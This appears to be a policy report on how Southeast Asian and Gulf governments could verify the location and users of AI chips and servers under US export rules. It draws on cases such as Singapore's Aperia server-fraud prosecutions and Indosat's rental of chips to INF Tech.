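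The first phase of Thailand's export and re-export permit requirements covers only Category 0, which consists of nuclear materials, facilities and equipment (KPMG's *New permit requirements for exports and re-exports of certain dual-use items* (2026)). According to Thomson Reuters' *Thailand imposes export and re-export permit requirements on selected nuclear-related dual-use goods*, it applies only to goods whose control codes begin with 0A, 0B or 0C. AI chips belong in Category 3 (electronics) and AI servers in Category 4 (computers) of the European Union list on which Thailand modelled its own. Alvarez & Marsal (2025) count 1,775 items in ten categories on the Thai list, so most of it is not yet covered. DHL refers to a phased schedule for bringing items under the requirements.

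Even when the later categories come into force, their technical limits will need to be set carefully. The European list's long-standing limit for computers is 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI mostly does not. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips scores about 245. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit speed from a later chip, the B300, so a server with eight of those scores about 9, although it is much faster at AI work. A Thai list that relied on this measure alone would control the H100 server but not the B300 server.

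The licensing system itself looks quite good. FedEx's *New Export Control Requirements for Potential Dual-Use Items (DUI)* explains the procedure. An exporter enters the tariff code in an online system called e-TCWMD. If the code is not on the control list, the goods can leave without a licence. If it is, the exporter must compare the product's specifications with the controlled limits and obtain either a licence or an exemption code. The customs system blocks the shipment if the exporter has neither.

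Exporters who need a licence must supply product specifications and an end-use statement, and notify the department again before shipping (PwC's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026)).

If the ministry added tariff code 8471.50, every declared export of a server would have to pass through this system. Exporters of ordinary servers would complain about having to collect exemption codes, but Thailand would gain a record of the AI servers leaving the country and a way to block them at customs. Malaysia handles the forms for its AI chip rule by email. Thailand has a better system but does not yet apply it to AI chips.

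This system would not stop a smuggler who declared servers as something else, because customs officers would still have to open the boxes to find them. Thai customs has traditionally rewarded officers for such finds with a share of fines and seized goods. Mondaq reports that a December 2025 regulation excluded senior officials from these payments and that a draft amendment would abolish the payments. Abolishing them is a sensible measure against corruption, but it may give officers less reason to search for misdeclared goods.

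When the commerce ministry launched the licensing scheme, the minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, presented it as proof that Thailand was "a transparent, responsible nation with a strong control system" (The Nation's *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports*). Her stated aims included attracting investment and complying with a United Nations resolution on weapons.

### The promoter with the right to enter

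Thailand's Board of Investment (BOI), whose job is to attract data centres, is also the Thai body best placed to inspect them. Under the Investment Promotion Act of 1977, BOI officials can enter a promoted company's premises during working hours and examine documents and equipment connected with the promoted activity. The BOI can also attach conditions to tax breaks and withdraw the breaks if a company ignores the conditions. It could therefore require a register of AI chips or a list of large customers as a condition of future promotion, without new legislation.

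These powers cover promoted companies. A tenant that brings its own servers into a promoted company's data hall may have no promotion certificate to lose, and the same may be true of a trading company that imports servers and sends them on from a warehouse.

The BOI has taken on some enforcement work. After unconfirmed reports that firms in Thailand were re-exporting Nvidia chips to China, it announced a partnership with the Customs Department aimed at overseeing all electronics imports and exports, according to an undated article in The Nation. It said it would refuse incentives to "pass-through" businesses that import components for simple assembly and immediate export, and would revoke the privileges of firms that misrepresent where their goods come from.

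These measures mostly address false claims of origin, such as a manufacturer labelling Chinese goods "made in Thailand" to avoid a tariff. An audit of raw materials and production can catch that, but chip smugglers conceal the destination of goods. A real Super Micro server with truthful origin papers would pass an origin audit on its way to China. The promise to watch all electronics exports is more relevant, if customs has the staff to carry it out.

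Nobody in the Thai government had the job of counting AI chips or asking who used them. An official who had noticed OBON's imports would still have needed to find a Thai offence, such as a false export declaration, before opening a case. These legal limits are a simpler explanation for official inaction than enthusiasm for the national AI programme, and there is no public evidence that such enthusiasm made officials ignore OBON.

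The BOI's reaction to the American licence requirement shows the conflict of interest more clearly. On 18 November the board's secretary-general, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, said the requirement should not affect Thailand, because promoted projects were already of good quality and transparent, and the main digital investors were American companies such as Google, Microsoft and AWS (Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026)). He may well be right about most of the investment. But the BOI approved these projects itself, so its assurance that they are transparent is weak evidence about who will use the chips.

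The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy research body, examined the same investments and was less sure. The BOI approved 42 data-centre projects worth more than 750 billion baht between 2024 and 2026. TDRI's preliminary search found at least two with Chinese parent companies, worth 95 billion baht, but the BOI's more detailed data showed ten, according to Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป...* (2026). The BOI therefore knew of eight Chinese-owned projects that TDRI had missed.

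This suggests that the BOI has useful ownership records, at least for the investors who apply to it, and could pass them to whichever agency checks chips. Those records would help less with checking the customers of a Thai-owned cloud company. TDRI puts 17 projects, worth 322 billion baht, in a middle group of Thai companies and their partners. It expects companies in this group that rent out processors to need complicated customer checks, even though their own ownership raises no security problem.

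### Bangkok's response to the licence requirement

Other Thai officials were more candid than the BOI. Santitarn Sathirathai, an assistant minister at the finance ministry, called the licence an extra step, not a ban, and compared it to a bank's identity checks on customers. He also said Thailand itself had to know who owned each data centre, whom it served and how it used the technology (Posttoday's *สันติธาร ชี้สหรัฐคุมชิป AI...* (2026)). That describes almost all of end-use verification, and he presented it as something Thailand should be doing anyway.

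Thailand's commerce ministry first looked for the chips in its import statistics. Bangkokbiznews' *“ศุภจี” เร่งประเมินผลกระทบสหรัฐฯ...* (2026) gives the American share of the country's chip imports as 6–7 per cent in one passage and 0.7 per cent in another. Suphajee took the smaller figure as a sign that the effect might be limited.

Neither figure measures Thailand's exposure. Import statistics that record where a shipment came from would count a server bought through Taiwan as an import from Taiwan, even if it contained Nvidia chips and was subject to American rules. The indictment describes that route. A country could buy nothing directly from the United States and still depend on American chips for all its AI data centres. Suphajee did add that the assessment would need several agencies and that import figures could not settle the matter, because the American rule also covered renting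 chips and serving customers in third countries.

The central bank also expected a limited impact, provided that Thai businesses could meet the American requirements and "clarify their investments" (Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026)). To meet those requirements, a Thai industry source said, operators would need to spend money on customer-checking systems and on staff who understand foreign rules (The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026)). A Thai regulator that wanted to verify the results of those checks would be looking for the same kind of staff.

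Timing may partly explain the mild official tone. On 17 November, Thailand's prime minister and President Trump signed a joint statement on a trade agreement whose details the two countries still had to settle. Bloomberg reports that Washington had previously planned or considered chip controls for Thailand three times, once specifically because of smuggling, without going ahead.

### An Indonesian operator with a customer in Shanghai

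In Indonesia's best-known case, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was getting access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The case involves no false labels or missing servers. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server builder. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, one of Indonesia's largest telecoms companies. Indosat reportedly had INF Tech lined up as the customer.

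The figures are consistent, since 32 racks of 72 chips make 2,304 chips, at about $3.1 million a rack. INF Tech said it did no military research and followed American export rules.

On the usual reading of US export rules at the time, nobody had broken them. Inspur, a Chinese server company on the Entity List, owned about a third of Aivres, but Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export. Even the suspended 50 per cent rule would not have covered a one-third stake. Aivres could ship to Indonesia without a licence because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Renting the chips to INF Tech was not an export either, under advisory opinions BIS had issued years before.

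The chain has two weaker points. First, the 2023 headquarters requirement depended on the buyer's parent, and Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong jointly control Indosat. Since American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, a careful exporter would have asked its lawyers which of the two counted as the ultimate parent. Second, Indosat would be more exposed than a public cloud to BIS's argument that such chips were "for" a Chinese company all along, because it reportedly had INF Tech lined up as the customer.

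The position is much clearer under the November 2026 rule. Thirty-two racks supply 92,160,000 TPP, more than seven times the threshold for the data-centre licence. If INF Tech still uses them all, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February 2027. Indosat could stay below the threshold by cutting INF Tech to four racks, which supply 11,520,000 TPP, if it served no other Chinese-owned customers.

### What Indonesian law allows a regulator to do

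Indonesia has no comprehensive strategic trade law like Malaysia's or Thailand's, but separate laws cover nuclear materials, chemical weapons and defence equipment. The Trade Law of 2014 also lets the government restrict exports to protect national security, so the trade ministry would probably not need a new statute to require permits for AI chips leaving the country. Such a permit would not have affected INF Tech, which needed the chips to stay in Indonesia.

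Records that could help with verification are spread over several ministries in Indonesia, as they are in Thailand.

| Country | Body | What its records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Board of Investment | Promoted projects, their investors and planned spending |
| Thailand | Customs Department | Importers, exporters, declared goods and values |
| Thailand | Department of Foreign Trade | Licence applications and end-use statements for controlled exports |
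| Thailand | Department of Business Development | Shareholders of Thai companies |
| Indonesia | Ministry of Investment | Business licences and planned investment |
| Indonesia | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Registered online services, including cloud services |
| Indonesia | Customs and Excise | Importers, exporters, declared goods and values |
| Indonesia | Ministry of Law | Shareholders and declared beneficial owners |

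None of these records lists AI chips by site, but the Indonesian communications ministry has a power that could help it inspect them. A 2020 regulation requires private operators of online systems to register and to give the authorities access to their systems and data for supervision. The ministry wrote it mainly with online content and data in mind, and Indosat could argue that a cluster rented to a single company falls outside it. The ministry has enforced the regulation before, temporarily blocking PayPal and the games shop Steam in 2022 because they had not registered on time.

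The state also has a commercial interest in Indosat. It kept a 9.6 per cent stake when the company merged with a rival in 2022, and in July 2025 the communications ministry joined Indosat, Nvidia and Cisco in launching a national AI centre. A communications ministry official who asked Indosat about its Chinese customer would therefore have been questioning the ministry's own partner. But the government also had an easy way to ask, since a shareholder and partner can often get an answer without using legal powers.

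Suppose the official had asked in 2025 and Indosat had produced the INF Tech contract. He would have known the user, the number of chips and their location, which is more than most regulators learn. He could have warned Indosat that American policy might change, or required companies to disclose large foreign customers to qualify for future incentives. But he could not have prosecuted anyone for the rental, because Indonesian law allowed it. He might also have got into trouble for passing the contract to BIS, unless a law or agreement let him share a company's confidential documents with a foreign government.

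In a joint statement on trade in July 2025, Indonesia had already agreed with the United States to cooperate on export controls. But this general commitment does not specify which documents Indonesian officials may demand from Indosat or send to Washington.

Indonesia's official response to the licence requirement is much less well documented than Thailand's. The commercial effect was quick in both countries. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in late November Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

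If Indosat applies to BIS for a data-centre licence, the communications ministry could ask Indosat for a copy of the application. An application for 32 racks should identify the Chinese customer and the computing power it uses. Just by sending a letter, the ministry would then have its first verified entry in a register of AI chips, or at least a claim specific enough to check.

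## Singapore: what a well-resourced regulator can and cannot see

In a joint operation with Singapore Customs on 26 February 2025, Singapore police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). They were investigating servers that probably contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore is a rich state with an experienced customs service, and it acted nearly five months before Malaysia required permits to export AI chips. Its authorities have still not said publicly where the servers ended up.

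### The strategic trade law and the fraud offence

Singapore Customs administers the country's strategic trade law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which dates from 2002, eight years before Malaysia's. The Act covers exports, transhipment, transit, brokering and electronic transfers of technology, but it requires permits for fewer goods in transhipment than for exports. It also has a catch-all control much like section 12 of the Malaysian Act. Traders file declarations and permit applications through TradeNet, an electronic system introduced in 1989.

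Singapore's control list closely follows the European Union's. If it relies on the EU's long-standing limit on 64-bit speed, an H100 server needs an export permit, but a B300 server needs one only if another entry covers it. A Thai list would have the same gap.

Breaking an American export rule is not in itself an offence in Singapore. In its statement *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs says that Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. Singapore expects companies to take such controls into account and does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get round them "through fraud or dishonest practices".

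The police become involved when a case involves fraud. Section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers false statements in connection with a contract for goods or services, carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, compared with two years for a first offence under the strategic trade law.

Suppose a buyer in Singapore orders 50 servers, and American rules oblige the server builder to ask who will use them. The buyer names his own company, although he has already agreed to sell the servers to someone else. Prosecutors can charge him over that answer without proving that he broke American law, or even that the servers contained restricted chips.

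However, the offence requires a lie. If a cloud company openly told its supplier that it would rent the servers to a Chinese customer, the supplier might refuse the sale, but Singapore's police would have no such fraud to investigate.

### The prosecution over US$390 million of servers

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, which did not come from any government. At a press conference in March 2025, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Ten days later, prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*, 2025). A defence lawyer asked for proof of that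 figure.

Prosecutors have since brought charges in several rounds.

| Date | Accused | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming | Fraud on server suppliers |
| 2 April 2026 | Jenny Lim | Conspiracy in the same fraud |
| 1 and 6 July 2026 | The same four people; three Aperia companies; Luxuriate Your Life | More fraud charges; money laundering by Wei, Woon and Lim; fraudulent trading by Li |
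| 13 November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe; Superphi; NJ Global Financial | Acquiring the benefits of Aperia's alleged fraud |

Wei was chief executive of the Aperia Group, Lim its finance chief and Woon its head of sales. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The early charge sheets quote a promise not to transfer the items to anyone other than the authorised recipient or end users (Reuters, *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*).

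Li's case is closer to the cloud business. He allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. If the company had done so, the statement about leasing would have been true whoever the customers were. A supplier that accepts "leasing" as an end use therefore learns who will hold the servers without finding out who will use them.

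The four charged in July were the first companies that Singapore prosecuted in these investigations, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Singapore Law Watch reports five fraud counts against Aperia International and two against Aperia Cloud Services (II).

Singapore also brought the charges over 917 servers, which came from the same investigation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly acquired the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates these from May 2024 to February 2025. That is about one transaction a week, averaging about 22 servers each.

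Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. He is accused of consenting to money-laundering offences by the two companies (CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026)). Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from Aperia's fraud. Prosecutors are treating the servers as proceeds of crime, which lets them pursue later buyers who never made a statement to Dell or Super Micro. Each of Shi's 41 charges carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000.

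The 917 servers may account for much of the US$390 million. The servers that Malaysian customs intercepted in October 2026 were worth about US$410,000 each, and at that price US$390 million would buy about 950. But server prices vary widely, and prosecutors have not publicly matched the two figures.

Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). According to wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*, his plea covered all 11 charges against him, and the Aperia Group also denies the allegations. AsiaOne's account of the November charges, more than 20 months after the first men appeared in court, mentions no convictions. Hess describes the servers as rerouted to China, but the police have publicly traced them only as far as Malaysia.

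### What the police could prove at home

Much of the evidence for these charges should be in Singapore. If Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies, its invoices, bank records and messages would be strong evidence that it was not the servers' end user. The police could seize those records without knowing which country the servers were in. This is probably the main advantage of charging people with defrauding the suppliers.

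Singapore also has the resources to trace the money. The Commercial Affairs Department, the police unit for financial crime, has been investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Police have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Together these assets are worth about US$43 million, or a ninth of the US$390 million in transactions. That is a substantial share to secure before trial, since most of the money was presumably spent on the servers.

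None of this stopped the purchases at the time. The alleged false statements to suppliers continued for about 15 months, and the authorities say the tip-off, not customs data, started the inquiry. If the exporters filed declarations naming a buyer in Malaysia, Customs had little reason to object, because Malaysia was a lawful destination and Singapore was not responsible for enforcing the American rules.

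Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore's own agencies might also have been deceived, through customs documents and other declarations that misstated the servers' final destination. Customs was investigating possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, but the charges police have since announced mainly concern the proceeds and statements made to suppliers.

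Prosecutors may prefer the offence with the longer sentence, but a shortage of foreign evidence could also explain the difference. They must show that Aperia passed the servers on to prove that it lied to Dell about being the end user. To prove that an exporter lied to Customs about Malaysia being the final destination, they must show that the exporter knew the servers would go elsewhere, which is much easier with records of the onward shipment.

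### The records in Malaysia and the United States

Shanmugam said Singapore had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information because "we have no visibility beyond our borders". The Edge Malaysia reported at the time that Malaysia was also investigating whether anyone had broken its laws.

Malaysia could provide only limited records. Its permit requirement began in July 2025, after the alleged purchases had ended, so the trade ministry would have no permit files on servers that left the country earlier. Customs might have export declarations, but a smuggler could have described the servers as ordinary computer parts.

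The two governments' accounts of their cooperation also differ somewhat. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it sought information from "destination jurisdictions" for its investigations, which include one into Megaspeed. According to Teoh, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that his country had received no formal request from Singapore about Megaspeed. Both accounts could be right if Singapore's police asked their counterparts informally or asked about other companies.

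Singapore has complained more openly about the United States. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Super Micro provided "limited cooperation", and that at a meeting on 7 July 2025 police and state lawyers asked American authorities to help secure more. Police have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025, with limited results. Super Micro claims to have cooperated, according to *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's...* (Prior, 2026).

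Super Micro is also one of the suppliers the accused allegedly deceived. Its order files should show what the buyers said, and its sales staff could testify whether they believed it. A defence lawyer may well argue that the staff didn't believe it, and point to the American indictment of a Super Micro co-founder over sales to a different company. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and even if he knew of a diversion, the firm's compliance staff might not have. The American prosecutors may also be reluctant to share evidence before their own trial.

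More officers in Singapore would not solve this problem, because they could search another 22 offices and still lack Super Micro's internal emails. The supplier state wants help enforcing its rules, but it also has access to some of the evidence the host state needs.

### Billing location and physical location

Nvidia billed far more to Singapore than it delivered there. Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of the company's billings in the third quarter of its 2025 financial year, second only to the United States (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). But in February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade, told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore represented less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

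Nvidia's revenue that quarter was about US$35 billion, so it billed about US$7.7 billion to Singapore. At the minister's rate, deliveries there would have been worth less than US$350 million. If the two percentages cover the same period, less than a twentieth of what Nvidia billed to Singapore arrived there.

Such a gap can arise for ordinary reasons. A multinational may have a regional purchasing office in Singapore that pays for servers in Japan or Australia. The high billing share is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but the low delivery share does not rule it out, because it does not show where the other goods went.

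| Route of the server | What Singapore can see | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to a data centre in Singapore | Import declaration, building, local operator and its contracts | Ownership of foreign customers |
| Passes through Singapore to Malaysia | Shipping documents, the goods themselves, local buyer and seller | Whether the goods stayed in Malaysia |
| Billed to Singapore, shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia | Invoice, payments and company accounts | Proof of delivery and everything after it |

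The servers in the police investigations took the second route. The Ministry of Home Affairs says they went through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". Officers could in principle have opened the crates, but genuine servers addressed to Malaysia would not have looked suspicious.

On the third route, the chips never pass through Singapore, so Customs has no crates to inspect and receives no import or export declaration. The invoice is recorded in company accounts that nobody outside the firm may examine until after the year ends. The fraud offence can still apply if the buyer lied to the supplier from an office in Singapore. The strategic trade law's brokering controls might also apply to a company that arranges a shipment between two other countries, but they cover a narrower list of goods than the export controls.

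Aperia bought from server builders, so Nvidia's billing figures might not show its purchases. Nvidia may have recorded the chips as sales to Dell in the United States or Asus in Taiwan. Neither the 22 per cent nor the 1 per cent measures the total flow of AI chips through Singaporean companies.

Staff shortages therefore seem to explain little of what Singapore cannot see. Some of the gap comes from its choice not to enforce American rules, and much of the rest exists because the relevant records and goods are in other countries. Mako's argument could still hold for Singapore's neighbours, which have weaker systems, but Singapore's case suggests that even with systems as good as its own, they would be unable to answer some of Washington's questions on their own.

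### Singapore's response to being named

When BIS included Singapore in its country licence, the government avoided a public quarrel. Within hours, two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The ministries wanted to find a way to give Singapore companies "trusted access" to chips. Garekar expects the exemption for American companies to create a two-tier market in Singapore.

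Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated on 24 November that Singapore does not enforce American export controls. He said it was working with Washington on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", but lacked full information on where the chips finally went (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore had asked the United States for information, he said, but had not received all of it.

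The government has become less confident in its existing rules. In March 2025 Shanmugam thought Singapore's laws were adequate for its domestic situation, though he did not rule out changing them. On 27 November 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government was reviewing how to strengthen regulation and monitoring (Lim, 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*). He called the present system quite comprehensive for activities in Singapore, but said the country needed evidence from others because it could not investigate abroad.

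The government has not yet decided what the new measures will be. One option would be to make companies in Singapore report large purchases of AI servers, with serial numbers, delivery addresses and the next buyer, even when the goods never enter the country. Singapore would then be enforcing its own reporting law, and police could compare the reports with suppliers' records without waiting for a tip-off. But traders could avoid the requirement by moving their invoicing to another country, and Singapore's authorities would then no longer see the payments either.

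## The Gulf states: verification by agreement with the United States

Exporters have needed a BIS licence since October 2023 to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. They generally needed none for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia until November 2026. The rules differed because BIS extended its chip controls in 2023 to countries it already listed for missile-technology reasons, including both Gulf states. This had little to do with data centres, but the licence requirement allowed the US government to set terms before the chips reached the Gulf. American officials can make a sale conditional on being told how many chips are in Abu Dhabi and who uses them.

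### The Data Center Validated End User programme

BIS turned this kind of bargain into a standing programme in October 2024. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed a data centre to apply for approval once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that the programme was voluntary; a company could still apply for ordinary licences.

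Applicants had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it, and describe any business with parties on the Entity List and similar American lists. They also had to explain who could enter the building and log in to the servers, and how much computing power each end use would need. If an operator had told BIS that its customers needed 2,000 chips for hospital software, BIS could later ask why it was ordering 10,000.

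A company needed its host government's help to get through the process. BIS would consider whether that government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips, so the government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments. US officials would also look at the country's own export controls.

Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. An operator that later turned them away would risk losing its supply of chips.

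Approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year on their inventory, the date and recipient of each delivery, their use of the computing power, and their customers. A tenant like Speedmatrix would have had to name its customers every six months. Operators could move chips within the country only to another of their own approved sites.

In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule split the programme into "universal" and "national" approvals. An operator had to own its chips to apply for national approval, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a notice to exporters. A landlord therefore could not apply on behalf of a tenant that brought its own servers. The guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, require a chip count for each facility, including chips lost, broken or resold. They also require an accredited outside assessor to attest every year that the site meets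 American security standards. National approval requires the host government to have an arrangement with the United States.

The programme's guidelines were still in the regulations in late August 2026, but they were introduced with the Diffusion Rule, which is not enforced. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the head of BIS told Congress in July that the administration no longer intended to replace that rule.

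BIS does not appear to have announced the admission of any data centre, and the Gulf companies got their chips by other means. BIS had expected only about ten applications. Admission requires a unanimous vote of a committee that includes the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, so any one department can block a candidate.

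### The approvals of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft received the first large licences for the UAE. It gives its totals in "A100 equivalents", based on an older Nvidia chip, while the Commerce Department counts in GB300s, which are much faster.

| Date | Recipient | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
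| November 2025 | G42, in the UAE | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, in the UAE | No limit stated |

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group, Core42 is its cloud company, and Humain is a Saudi AI company. According to Nvidia's figures, a GB300 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100. If Microsoft used that ratio, its September licence covered about 7,500 GB300s, roughly a fifth of the number G42 was allowed two months later.

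G42's allowance of 35,000 chips is small compared with what the UAE plans to build. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington research organisation, estimates that one gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips. On that basis, G42's allowance would need about 70 megawatts, and the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would hold about 2.5 million chips. A monitoring system that works for the first allowance would have to track about 70 times as many chips at the full campus.

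The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), went much further than the licences. It lets listed recipients receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, although BIS says it intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences.

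The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives further notice. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS has not defined this phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority stake to Americans, or merely registering a parent company in Delaware, and these would have very different effects on who controls the chips.

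Companies outside the list can apply to join it. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Under the 2024 programme, the defence and energy departments could each have blocked a candidate.

### Conditions that the public cannot read

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still unsettled at the announcement.

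The unused programme is probably the best public guide to the conditions on the Gulf licences. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the administration has applied many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks and other controls case by case. If the Gulf licences follow the same model, G42 and Humain must count their chips by site, keep usage logs and screen customers, but this is an inference that outsiders cannot check.

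More is known about G42 because it publicizes its arrangements. G42 says it will keep American chips under a set of controls called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from the American and Emirati governments. The controls include restricted physical and network access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated equipment. G42 says they follow the principles of an American government security standard, but it has not published an assessor's certificate, a customer policy or a chip count.

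G42 has also announced that it intends to build a "common operating picture", which would show continuously where the chips are and whether their use is authorised. At a meeting in March 2026, American officials acknowledged that the existing environment was operational, while G42 and its partners were still exploring the common operating picture (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, but there are no results yet to judge it by.

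Microsoft and G42 have a separate agreement, made in April 2024 when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Its title, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is misleading because the parties are two private companies, although they consulted both governments closely. Microsoft says the agreement binds both companies to meet or exceed American standards on security, export controls and customer checks. The text isn't public either.

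BIS normally attaches conditions to a licence, but under the July rule G42 no longer needs a licence for new chips. The rule sets no reporting or inventory requirements for approved recipients. Under the 2024 programme, conditions on a chip lapse once it no longer needs a licence for its destination. If the conditions in the November 2025 licences work the same way, the July rule may have released G42 from some of them.

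Other obligations could fill the gap. In their March statement, which UAE Preferred reproduces in part, the two governments refer to "jointly agreed security and governance requirements", which may not depend on a licence. BIS can also refuse to extend G42's approval in April. And G42 would presumably still need a data-centre licence to serve Chinese-owned companies on a large scale.

### Who does the checking

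Operators appear to do most of the daily verification work. They admit staff, record deliveries, keep logs and decide which customers to accept. At its sites in the UAE, Microsoft both holds the licence and runs the cloud, so it can look up its customers directly, which is an advantage over Johor, where records are scattered.

But Microsoft is a poor choice of auditor for G42. It owns part of the company and relies on it as a local partner, so a serious finding would damage its investment. It also has a strong reason to be careful, since a scandal in Abu Dhabi could endanger its licences elsewhere. A regulator would want someone with neither interest to check the records.

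In May 2025, the UAE's ambassador to Washington promised regular audits, "third-party validations" and active oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). He did not name an auditor or an Emirati agency, or say who would pay the auditor and receive its reports.

The US government sets the standard and decides who gets chips. The Commerce Department says its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance continuously, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE.

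The host regulator's role is the least clear. The Federal Register describes the UAE's strategic trade control system as the leading one in the region. Such a system can stop chips from leaving the country illegally, but neither government has described Emirati inspectors counting G42's servers or reading its customer list. Any such inspectors would be in a difficult position, because G42's chairman has been Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser.

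On the public evidence, the Gulf arrangements do not require a capable host regulator. They assign verification to the operator and the US government. An Emirati ministry might learn much by taking part, but it could also leave the work to others and learn little.

### What the host state gains

The most obvious gain is access. The UAE went from individual licences to licence-free imports for its largest users in less than a year, while suppliers were halting shipments to Malaysia by the end of 2026. Verification was not the only reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the press release on the July rule, also cites the UAE's military support and its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States. A country with equally good chip records but no such commitments might have received less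 access.

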